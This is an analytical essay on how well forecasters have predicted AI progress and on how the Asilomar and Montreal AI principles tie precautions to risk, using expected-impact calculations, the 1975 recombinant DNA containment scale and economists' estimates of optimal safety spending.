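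After the first MATH surprise, some forecasters overcorrected. Metaculus users' median forecast for June 2023 was 76.3%, and the result fell below the range they thought most likely, about 71% to 80%. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU, but both results fell well inside his range. Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH that year but were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal, ahead of the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. The experts he had talked to informally a year earlier had done worse than professional forecasters, and he guessed that formal predictions with a small reward made people try harder.

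The clearest cases of excess optimism concern abilities broader than a test score measures. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described AI progress over the next few years in detail. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* summarises its worldview as one in which automating AI research produces a surge in capabilities and, with it, a range of risks to humanity. Kokotajlo and his collaborators now judge that the scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred.

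Between 2025 and 2026, Metaculus users also moved their median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a set list of tests, to a later year. Part of such a shift can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives a 10% chance to each of the next ten years, so her median is the end of the fifth year. If the first year passes without the event, nine equally likely years remain, and her median moves half a year later. Only a larger shift means that people found progress disappointing, and even then nobody can score the revised forecast yet.

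### The moving date for human-level AI

The longest-running surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked published AI researchers about the future since 2016. Its main question concerns when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey team combines the answers into the year by which the chance reaches 50%. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, that year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the one researchers answered in December 2024. The team published the December 2024 results in September 2026.

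The survey's forecast date has moved 19 years earlier in eight years, and every revision has made it earlier. If respondents had been weighing the evidence well, some revisions should have made it later. The pattern suggests that they kept underestimating progress, but none of the four forecast dates has arrived, so nobody can yet say which edition was most accurate.

Some of the shift in forecasts may come from changes in who answered. AI Impacts reported that the 2022 edition had about 700 participants from two conferences, and the 2023 edition had 2,778 from six leading venues. Most of the questions were identical, so the wording explains little. The largest jump, 12 years, coincided with both the change of sample and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the published medians cannot separate the two effects. The latest edition drew on six venues again, and its forecast date was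 still five years earlier. For that edition, the team invited 19,874 researchers, 2,052 replied, and 1,580 remained after screening. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do, which could bias results the other way. It also found that the framing of a question strongly affects the answers. In the latest AI Impacts edition, researchers who estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation gave 2098, 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. The two questions are nearly equivalent, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the gap between the answers is almost three times as large as the whole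 shift since 2016.

Forecasts in other recent surveys vary just as widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026 and used a looser definition, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it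 within two years.

Four people in the Cybernews sample (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be achieved. Just over half thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough, which is a limit on current methods, not on AI itself. The sample is small and may not be typical, but researchers seem to disagree much more about when AGI will arrive than about whether a permanent limit exists.

### From test scores to the world

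Forecasters who underestimate AI's progress on a benchmark have not necessarily underestimated what it can do for a hospital or a laboratory, partly because developers can train models for a particular test. Steinhardt attributed part of the 2023 gain on MATH to further training of GPT-4 on mathematical material, which might not help with anything else. The gain on MMLU came mainly from larger models with no special training for the test, so it was better evidence of general improvement. Benchmarks also tend to consist of short questions that are easy to mark, whereas much real work is long and has no answer key.

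In a randomised laboratory trial published in 2026, novices who had help from AI models of mid-2025 did not perform significantly better than novices without it. Anyone who had inferred from the models' exam scores that they would make beginners competent at laboratory work would have expected too much. However, the result is compatible with a modest benefit, and the trial did not cover the stronger models of 2026.

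The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. These results therefore don't show that either sceptics about catastrophe or people alarmed by it have better judgement. Many of the longer-term questions are due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

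Forecasting in general is more accurate than these cases might suggest. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened in 12 domains. But the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

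Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, sometimes by a wide margin, so anyone who proposes a low ceiling for a test should allow a good chance of being wrong within a year or two. Forecasts of broad abilities could be wrong by decades in either direction, and some of the boldest have already proved too early. This record is a good reason to keep an open mind about how capable AI can become, but a poor reason to assume that it has no upper limit. Passing a benchmark disproves only the limit that someone had set at that score, and there may be higher ones.

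## Matching mitigation to expected impact

Someone who keeps an open mind about how capable AI can become still has to decide how much to prepare for it. Two Asilomar principles, Importance and Risks, address how much preparation is needed, and both use the word "commensurate". Neither gives figures, so what they require of signatories depends on what that word means.

### From importance to expected impact

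The Importance principle calls for care in proportion to the change that advanced AI could bring, whether good or bad. Conn (2017) interviewed people who supported it for nearly opposite reasons in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*. Guruduth Banavar of IBM expected people working with AI to solve large problems in health, education and the environment. Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, expected misuse to do more damage as the technology became more capable. A company planning carefully for growth and a regulator planning carefully for accidents could both claim to follow the principle.

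The AI researcher Toby Walsh complained that any technology that changes society could replace AI in the principle, and that people had planned badly for fire, the internet and social media. His objection does little to weaken the principle, since he himself concluded that whatever should apply to groundbreaking technologies should apply to AI. Roman Yampolskiy went much further and said it is "impossible to over-prepare", but the principle calls for commensurate care, which implies that some amount of care is too much. Campaigners who called for a pause in AI training in 2023 cited the principle and complained that nobody was planning on the scale it required.

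The Risks principle is closer to a formula. The effort to mitigate a harm should match its expected impact, E = p × L, where p is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose a hospital's dosing software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that would kill 50 people. The expected impact is 0.05 deaths. If the chance were 1 in 10, the expected impact would be 5 deaths, and the hospital should make 100 times the effort if effort is proportional to E.

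The Risks principle scales effort to expected impact, so it doesn't need a minimum level of evidence, such as the "high probability" that triggers one of the Montreal demands. Weaker evidence lowers the estimated probability of harm, and so the effort required. But somebody has to estimate that probability, and the drafters did not say who. They also did not say who should make the effort, although they chose "must" where most of the list has "should".

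"Expected" also has an everyday meaning, in which a person who sees a 1% chance of disaster does not expect one and so would have nothing to do. The signatories quoted in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) mostly used the mathematical meaning. Yampolskiy argued that even a small probability becomes very important "once multiplied by all the people it will affect". Bart Selman was certain that the risk was above zero and thought the impact could be very high, but he wanted only part of the research community to work on it. People who agree on multiplying probability by impact can therefore still disagree widely about how much effort a risk deserves.

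### The containment scale of 1975

Scientists had already tried to match precautions to risk in 1975, at the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that the effectiveness of containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk", and that whatever scale of risks people agreed on, there should be "a commensurate scale of containment". The 2017 list also uses the word "commensurate", but it does not refer to this statement, so the overlap may be a coincidence. Unlike the AI drafters, the biologists then wrote out their scale of containment.

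| Risk level | Experiments | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The work creates new kinds of organism, but probably not more harmful or less treatable ones | Also no pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
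| Moderate | The work might create an agent that could cause significant disease or ecological disruption | Also gloves, negative air pressure, and host organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The resulting disease or disruption could be severe | Also air locks, showers, treatment of waste air and liquids, and rigorously tested hosts |

At the upper end of the scale, Berg and colleagues listed experiments that nobody should yet do in any existing laboratory. These included cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

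Under the 1975 rule, biologists had to match the effectiveness of containment to the risk, so an expensive laboratory that leaked would break the rule. The Risks principle refers to "efforts" instead, so a company that spends heavily on safety research and learns nothing has arguably complied.

The biologists also worked without numerical probabilities. They admitted that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and that they did not know how likely the dangers were. They chose to start with stricter standards, relax or tighten them as knowledge improved, and meet regularly to reassess the risks. They gave high priority to research on gaps in their knowledge, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world. The person in charge of each experiment had to tell the staff about its hazards before it began.

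According to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, the 1975 guidelines became the model for those of the US National Institutes of Health. The biologists could use an official classification of disease agents and laboratories already built to contain highly infectious ones, while AI researchers in 2017 had little comparable to draw on. This helps explain why the AI principle has no levels, but it doesn't make the principle easier to apply.

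### Tiny probabilities and very large numbers

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed the Asilomar principles but worried that expected-utility calculations might mislead people about very unlikely catastrophes. In Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*, he imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world and had a probability of 0.000001%. He said the large numbers in such a case would "break the formula every time".

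Whether they do depends on which people are counted. The table applies probabilities of 0.000001% and 1% to the 8 billion people now alive and to a population of 1 trillion that includes future generations. The last column uses an official value for a life. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, US agencies value the life of an average American at about $10 million or more when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost.

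| Probability | People counted | Expected lives lost | Value at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001% | 8 billion | 80 | $800 million |
| 1% | 8 billion | 80 million | $800 trillion |
| 0.000001% | 1 trillion | 10,000 | $100 billion |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 10 billion | $100,000 trillion |

In Lin's case, the formula gives a reasonable answer when only living people count. Removing the risk would be worth up to $800 million, or ten cents for each person on Earth. At a 1% risk, the formula is hard to act on because it justifies spending up to $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. The figure is so high partly because it applies an American value to everyone. If each country used a value in proportion to its income, the total would be nearer to one year's world output, since Jones puts the value of avoiding a 1% risk at $100,000 per American and US output at about $85,000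 per person. That is still a huge sum, but it would protect decades of remaining life, so people could reasonably spread the cost over many years.

Counting future generations removes any such limit. Jones notes that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill emphasise the potentially trillions of future people whose existence depends on present decisions. With just 1 trillion, a 1% risk means 10 billion expected lives lost, more than the number of people alive today. Even Lin's remote risk would then justify spending $100 billion. Lin pointed out that people can imagine all sorts of catastrophes from AI, robotics or genetic engineering. Spending that much on each of a thousand of them would take roughly the world's entire annual output.

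Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about arguments that rest on the long-term future. Such arguments imply that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people now alive, so democratic governments cannot use them to guide policy. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they think already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Their proposal answers Lin's objection to the Risks principle where that objection is strongest, but it does so by leaving most of the possible harm out of L, which people who care about future generations may not accept.

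### What "commensurate" could track

Lin also objected to the word "commensurate". He asked whether effort should depend on the probability of a harm, the level of damage, or expected utility, and warned that these could lead to different conclusions. Three invented risks illustrate how.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
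| Criminals use AI to make a virus | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| An AI system kills everyone (Lin's probability) | 0.000001% | 8 billion | 80 |

A planner who ranks risks by probability puts the most effort into the chatbot. Ranking by damage puts the system that kills everyone first, and ranking by probability times damage puts the virus first. The phrase "expected impact" favours multiplying. But the drafters also wrote "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and "especially" would be unnecessary if they only wanted people to multiply, because L already includes the size of a catastrophe. They may have wanted very large harms to count for more than their share of expected deaths. Expected utility allows this, since a planner can judge the death of everyone to be worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

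Multiplying probability by severity also leaves out who suffers the harm. Lin complained that two other Asilomar principles assume consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter. His example was severely harming a small group because it makes the wider community happier overall. The complaint applies at least as well to the Risks principle. The formula treats an expected loss of ten lives the same whether the ten are engineers who accepted the danger or neighbours whom nobody consulted.

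### Effort where it does some good

Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, thought the principle left out tractability, or how much progress people can make on a problem. He told Conn that attention to risks should be proportional to "the expected usefulness of the attention" rather than to the expected impact of the risks. A smaller risk may deserve more work than a larger one that nobody can do much about.

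Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on two risks. Risk A has a 1% chance of killing 90 million people, and risk B has a 10% chance of killing 1 million. Researchers have few ideas for reducing A, but they know how to test for the faults that cause B.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths averted by each $10 million | 100 | 5,000 |
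| Budget if effort follows expected impact | $90 million | $10 million |
| Budget if effort follows usefulness | $0 | $100 million |

Splitting the money by expected impact averts 5,900 deaths, 900 from A and 5,000 from B. Spending it all on B averts 50,000. In practice, the cheap improvements to B would eventually run out. Once another $10 million spent on B would avert fewer than 100 deaths, it should go to A instead.

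Soares's rule gives better results than proportional effort whenever people know what their work will achieve, but they often do not know until they have done some of it. If nobody studies risk A because nobody has ideas about it, nobody will get any. A planner who follows Soares therefore has to count gaining knowledge as one of the uses of attention, as the biologists of 1975 did when they gave priority to research on what they did not know.

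Some risks that mitigation cannot reduce are still avoidable, because people can decline to take them. Soares noted that the principle does not tell people to avoid actions with appreciable existential risks whenever possible. The 1975 scale listed experiments to defer, but the Risks principle gives AI developers no instruction for a danger that has a large E and that no effort can reduce. Soares's suggested replacement asks for "extraordinary care" in developing machines that learn and plan as well as people, and for enough trust among researchers that nobody feels pressured to rush. His version is more specific about the danger, but it gives even less guidance on how much to spend.

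Dan Weld endorsed the Risks principle with much the same unease he had about Capability Caution. He thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on how much it could do without a person. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes through an automated system far less intelligent than AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that cannot hurt anyone. Weld wanted more work on machine learning that explains its decisions, both because patients and doctors need it now and because nobody could trust an AGI without it. By Soares's standard, this work is a strong candidate because it would reduce two risks.

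### The bar for ignoring a risk

Lin worried that people would give remote catastrophes too much weight. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, worried that people would dismiss them too easily. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to the journal *Nature*, whose editors had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price objected that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the doomsday warnings with the certainty that such a large risk demands, though he did not claim that the warnings were right.

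One way to write Price's rule is that people may ignore a risk only if p × L is below some fixed amount. This product is the expected impact, but Price uses it to decide which risks deserve attention, whereas the Risks principle concerns how much effort each risk should get.

Price supported the rule with examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the burden of proof falls more heavily on one side because one kind of mistake is worse. Price concluded that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction from AI must meet a much higher standard than someone who wants it taken seriously.

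Price also suggested commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one per 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Lin's catastrophe, at 1 in 100 million, would fall below this bound. But Price's own rule requires adjusting the bound for the size of the harm, and he did not do so. If an airliner carries 150 people, a risk of 1 in 10 million means an expected 0.000015 deaths per flight. For the extinction of 8 billion people to have the same expected deaths, its probability would have to be about 1 in 500 trillion.

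Nobody could show that the probability of anything is that low, so the rule, applied strictly, would stop people from dismissing any story that ends in extinction. Manson made the same objection to the catastrophe principle. Price guards against this by advising people to listen to experts. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled the engineers who had designed its seals and warned that cold weather would make them fail. He accepts that the AI case is less clear, because AGI was not about to launch and leading researchers disagreed about the danger.

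The shuttle also shows that figures for p can differ widely, even for a machine that people have already built and flown. According to Price, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100, 1,000 times higher.

### Probabilities nobody can check

Estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI vary more widely, and nobody can test them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

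Past cases can't be used to estimate the probability of extinction by AI, because no earlier event resembles it. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but the extinction of animal species has little to do with whether people will build a superintelligence and lose control of it. Theory doesn't help either, because AI has no model like the one for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a catastrophic impact, which has never been observed, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as their size increases. Estimates for AI therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "feelings dressed up as numbers".

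In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a population of 8 billion, those probabilities imply 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the published graph. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

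A good forecasting record on other questions does not show whose risk estimates to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. She overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. With a common scoring rule, showing reliably that she was worse would take on the order of 100 million forecasts. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages cautious forecasters to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that people who believe AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers.

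Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments to choose policies that help across the whole range of risk estimates, including a negligible risk, and to reject restrictions on AI development. A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claims that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. The reader added that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

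Governments that decline to state probabilities still imply them through their decisions. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, it is worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 1 in 40 million, so an official who rejects it on grounds of cost has in effect judged the risk to be lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that no one knows whether the measure would halve the risk. Their position is therefore stronger against expensive measures with uncertain effects than against cheap ones.

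Narayanan and Kapoor also placed the burden of evidence on people who want to restrict the freedom of others, whereas Price placed it on those who dismiss the danger. The positions conflict less than they appear to, because a government can require little evidence before it pays for research and much more before it bans anything. The biologists of 1975 did not need a probability to do either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument undermines the use of the formula E = p × L with a specific p, but rough levels of risk may be enough to match safeguards to dangers.

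### Putting a figure on "commensurate"

The best-known attempt to say how far current efforts fall short is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 co-authors included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They called society's response "incommensurate" with the possibility of rapid, transformative progress. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

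The fraction ties safety spending to total AI spending rather than to a probability multiplied by a loss. The second Asilomar principle does much the same by asking that funding for research on beneficial use "accompany" investment in AI. Tying the two together is practical because companies know their budgets, while nobody knows the probability of harm. But it also means that the required spending doubles when budgets double, whether or not the danger has doubled.

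For regulation, Bengio and colleagues proposed something closer to the 1975 scale. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. In the meantime, companies would commit to specific safety measures if their systems showed specific dangerous capabilities. Developers would also carry the burden of proof that risks stay within acceptable limits. Under such rules, a regulator has to test what a system can do, which is hard, but does not have to estimate the probability of extinction. However, Bengio and colleagues warned that current evaluations can reveal dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out.

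Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, did start from a probability. His model has a person who each year divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the probability of extinction and V is the value of her remaining life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Together they make up the expected impact. The other term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, which is the tractability that Soares found missing. If spending has no effect, η is zero and so is s, however large the risk. With cautious figures of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so she should spend a little under 2% of her income.

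Jones's fuller calculation gives larger amounts. He assumed a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half, and supposed that devoting one year's output to it would remove half of that removable part. The best choice was to spend 15.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For someone who also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the share rises to 29.5%. Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he conceded that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount.

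Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from ranges he considered plausible. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The runs where it was zero combined a low risk with ineffective measures.

This makes the result sensitive to the probability that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, a risk of 0.5% justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, but a risk of 0.1% justifies no spending. In his simplified formula, spending falls to zero when the risk drops below about one-third of 1%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is barely above that, and it covers the period to 2100, not one decade. The value of η is just as uncertain, because Jones had no data on how much each dollar spent reduces the risk. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's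 business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was. His model also takes the development of AI as given, so it compares different amounts of mitigation but does not consider slower development.

Figures for actual spending on AI safety are much poorer. The 1–3% estimate is a share of publications, which may not match the share of money. If it did, reaching one-third would mean increasing safety work 11 to 33 times. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) converted Jones's results into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. The title implies that current spending is at most about $1.5 billion a year, since an OOM is an order of magnitude. But the post is anonymous and was drafted with AI help, so it is weak support for any total.

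One difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that companies try to make their systems more controllable and reliable as part of normal product development. Work that stops a chatbot from ignoring its instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. A company asked to spend one-third of its research budget on safety could meet much of that target by relabelling work it already does.

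## The prudence principle of the Montreal Declaration

The Montreal Declaration calls for caution but, unlike Asilomar's Risks principle, does not tie the effort required to a harm's expected impact. Its eighth principle states that everyone who helps to develop AI "must exercise caution" by anticipating, "as far as possible", the harmful effects of its use and taking "the appropriate measures to avoid them". Five sub-principles cover dual use, open access, testing, personal data and the disclosure of flaws.

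The Rio and Wingspread wordings apply once somebody has noticed a threat, whereas the main clause of the Montreal principle obliges people to look for one. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants and never asks whether it might mark down older people would be in breach, even if no critic had raised the question. The clause sets no minimum for the harm or the evidence, so any foreseeable adverse consequence counts. The words "as far as possible" adjust the duty to people's means, since a student cannot foresee as much as a company with a research department.

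The words "to avoid them" limit which measures are enough. Turner and Hartzell separated four kinds of measure, and only abstinence and prevention avoid a harm, so a fund to compensate the older applicants would not be enough. The word "appropriate" leaves open how much should be given up to avoid a harm. At the public workshops held for the declaration, one participant asked whether the goal of zero accidents was worth reaching "at all costs", and the drafters did not settle the question.

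The prudence principle uses the word "must", but nobody can enforce it. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who led the drafting, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the declaration "is not binding" and was meant to guide laws and industry standards, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He compared it with the Helsinki Declaration, a set of ethical rules for medical research on people.

### One French word, two English names

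The English text of the Montréal Declaration (2018) lists a "Caution Principle" in its table of contents but heads the page "Prudence Principle". The official website, *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "Prudence". The French version, Université de Montréal's *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), uses "prudence" throughout, so both English names correspond to one French word. The English text was probably translated from the French, because its clause on sharing flaws uses SAAD, the French abbreviation for data acquisition and archiving systems, while the rest of the text uses DAAS.

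The Montreal Declaration does not use *principe de précaution*, the standard French term for the precautionary principle. That choice suits the text, whose most specific restriction applies only to likely dangers.

The translation also affects the testing clause. The French word *sécurité* covers protection from both accidents and attackers. The translators wrote "safety" in the clause on open access and "security" in the one on testing, so an English reader might think that products only have to withstand attackers.

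### Who must do what, and when

| Sub-principle | Who acts | What they do | When | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Nobody named; public and private work both count | Develop mechanisms to limit harmful uses of AI research and systems | No time stated | "It is necessary" |
| Open access | Nobody named | Restrict open access to a system's algorithm, and its public dissemination | When misuse is dangerous and highly probable | "It is prudent" |
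| Testing | Nobody named; in practice, the developer or seller | Meet strict requirements and pass tests that harm nobody | Before the product reaches the market, whether paid or free | "must" |
| Data misuse | Nobody named; in practice, developers | Pre-empt the misuse of user data and keep personal data confidential | During development | "must" |
| Sharing flaws | Public institutions and businesses in dangerous sectors | Publish errors and flaws worldwide | After discovering them | "should" |

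Dual-use work can serve both good and harmful ends. For example, a program that searches for harmless drug molecules could be used to search for poisonous ones. The dual-use clause covers research as well as products, so it applies before anything is ready to sell. But the "mechanisms" it calls for could be anything from an independent review board to an extra question on a grant form.

The clause on data mostly repeats the declaration's privacy principle, which already requires confidentiality. The clause on flaws is more demanding than the declaration's principle on democratic participation, which requires people to report errors and security breaches to the authorities, stakeholders and anyone affected. The prudence principle also calls for flaws to be published worldwide in sectors that pose "a significant danger to personal integrity and social organization".

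Publication can be dangerous. If a company announces a fault in hospital dosing software before hospitals have installed the fix, an attacker can exploit the fault. Computer security researchers therefore often tell the maker first and publish later, but the Montreal clause does not allow for this delay. Workshop participants had raised the problem, and a June 2018 progress report recorded two warnings that transparency could expose systems to hacking (Université de Montréal, 2018).

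### Only when misuse is likely

The open-access clause is the only one of the five that calls for withholding an algorithm. It applies only when the misuse of a system "endangers public health or safety and has a high probability of occurrence".

Suppose that publishing a system's code would create a 5% chance that criminals use it to kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 50,000, so the Risks principle would require an enormous effort. But people would not ordinarily call 5% a high probability, so the Montreal clause does not clearly apply. It does clearly apply to a program with a 90% chance of a misuse that kills 20 people, even though the expected number of deaths is 18, about 1/2,800 as many.

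The French version applies when misuse can present "un danger sérieux" (a serious danger) to public safety or health "avec une probabilité élevée" (with a high probability). The high probability refers to the danger in the French and to the misuse in the English translation, which also drops the word "serious". This matters because misuse is often much more likely than harm. If a million people download a program and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them will is over 99.99%. Almost any popular program whose misuse could endanger the public would therefore meet the English condition.

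Whether the principle applies to the example of the criminals could then depend on which is unlikely, the attempt or its success. If they are almost certain to try but have only a 5% chance of success, the developer should arguably restrict access under the English text but not under the French. If there is only a 5% chance that they try, but they would be certain to succeed, neither text clearly applies. The expected number of deaths is about the same in both cases.

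A developer can still withhold a system when disaster is possible but unlikely, since the drafters wrote "when" and not "only when". The main clause may even require it. But most people would agree to restrict a system that will probably endanger public health, even without a precautionary principle. The hard cases are the unlikely disasters, and the only guidance developers have for those is the word "appropriate".

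### Testing every product

The testing clause applies whether or not anyone suspects that an AI system is dangerous. Before the system goes on the market, it must meet "strict reliability, security, and integrity requirements". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread participants wanted. A company with a new program for reading X-rays, for example, must test it even if critics haven't found a misdiagnosed patient. The tests must also be open to public authorities and stakeholders, so the company can't just announce that its product passed. Yoshua Bengio, one of the drafters, later demanded something similar for the most powerful systems.

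The Montreal Declaration does not define "strict." One respondent to the project's online survey proposed a rough threshold, that nobody should sell an AI if its creators cannot define "the reach and the limits" of its decision-making. That rule would have kept many machine learning products off the market, because makers often cannot say exactly when their products will fail.

The tests themselves must also not endanger lives, reduce people's quality of life, or damage their reputation or psychological integrity. Medical researchers accept some risk to consenting volunteers, but the Montreal clause makes no exception for consent. Taken literally, it would forbid manufacturers from testing self-driving cars in ordinary traffic, although they could hardly show that the cars are reliable there without such tests.

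The clause covers systems "placed on the market", including free ones. It might therefore not apply to a police force that builds a prediction tool for its own use. It probably would apply to a laboratory that publishes a free system for download, so the laboratory would have to test it before release, even if misuse were too unlikely to justify restricting access.

### The warning about calculation

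The declaration's preamble seems to reject Asilomar's approach altogether. It describes the "first danger" of AI development as the illusion "that we can master the future through calculations". It adds that tomorrow rarely resembles today in human affairs, and that numbers cannot determine what has moral value.

The drafters were warning mainly about governments and companies that run society by algorithm, not discussing how to assess risks. However, their point that the future rarely resembles the past also applies to estimates of expected impact. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly objected that past events cannot supply a probability of extinction by AI.

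The project's full report, *Report Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), argues that calculating consequences cannot settle some decisions on its own, because someone must first decide which outcomes are good. For example, it cannot settle whether to use nuclear weapons to kill as many people as possible and weaken an enemy country. The report does not object to calculation once people have chosen their goals. A planner who has already decided to minimise deaths could use expected impact without contradicting it.

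The two charters also differ over who judges risks. The Asilomar AI Principles tie mitigation to a risk's expected impact but do not say who should estimate it. The Montreal Declaration says it is "up to the citizens" to determine the ends that give meaning to risks, but it does not say how citizens should compare a remote catastrophe with a common accident. Its open-access clause also requires somebody to judge whether the probability of misuse is high.

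### Did citizens add caution?

A committee of nine academics and researchers wrote a preliminary version, which the organisers presented in November 2017. It listed seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Over 500 people then took part in 15 workshops between February and October 2018. They included members of the public, experts, and representatives of industry and professional bodies.

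The winter workshops had 45 discussion tables, each on education, justice and policing, work, health, or smart cities. Participants read a short story about AI in the near future, for example in a hospital or a connected refrigerator, then picked two or three issues to deal with by 2025 and proposed solutions. Responsibility was a priority at 29 tables, more than any other value, and democracy at 16. Caution was not on the list of values, so no table could choose it.

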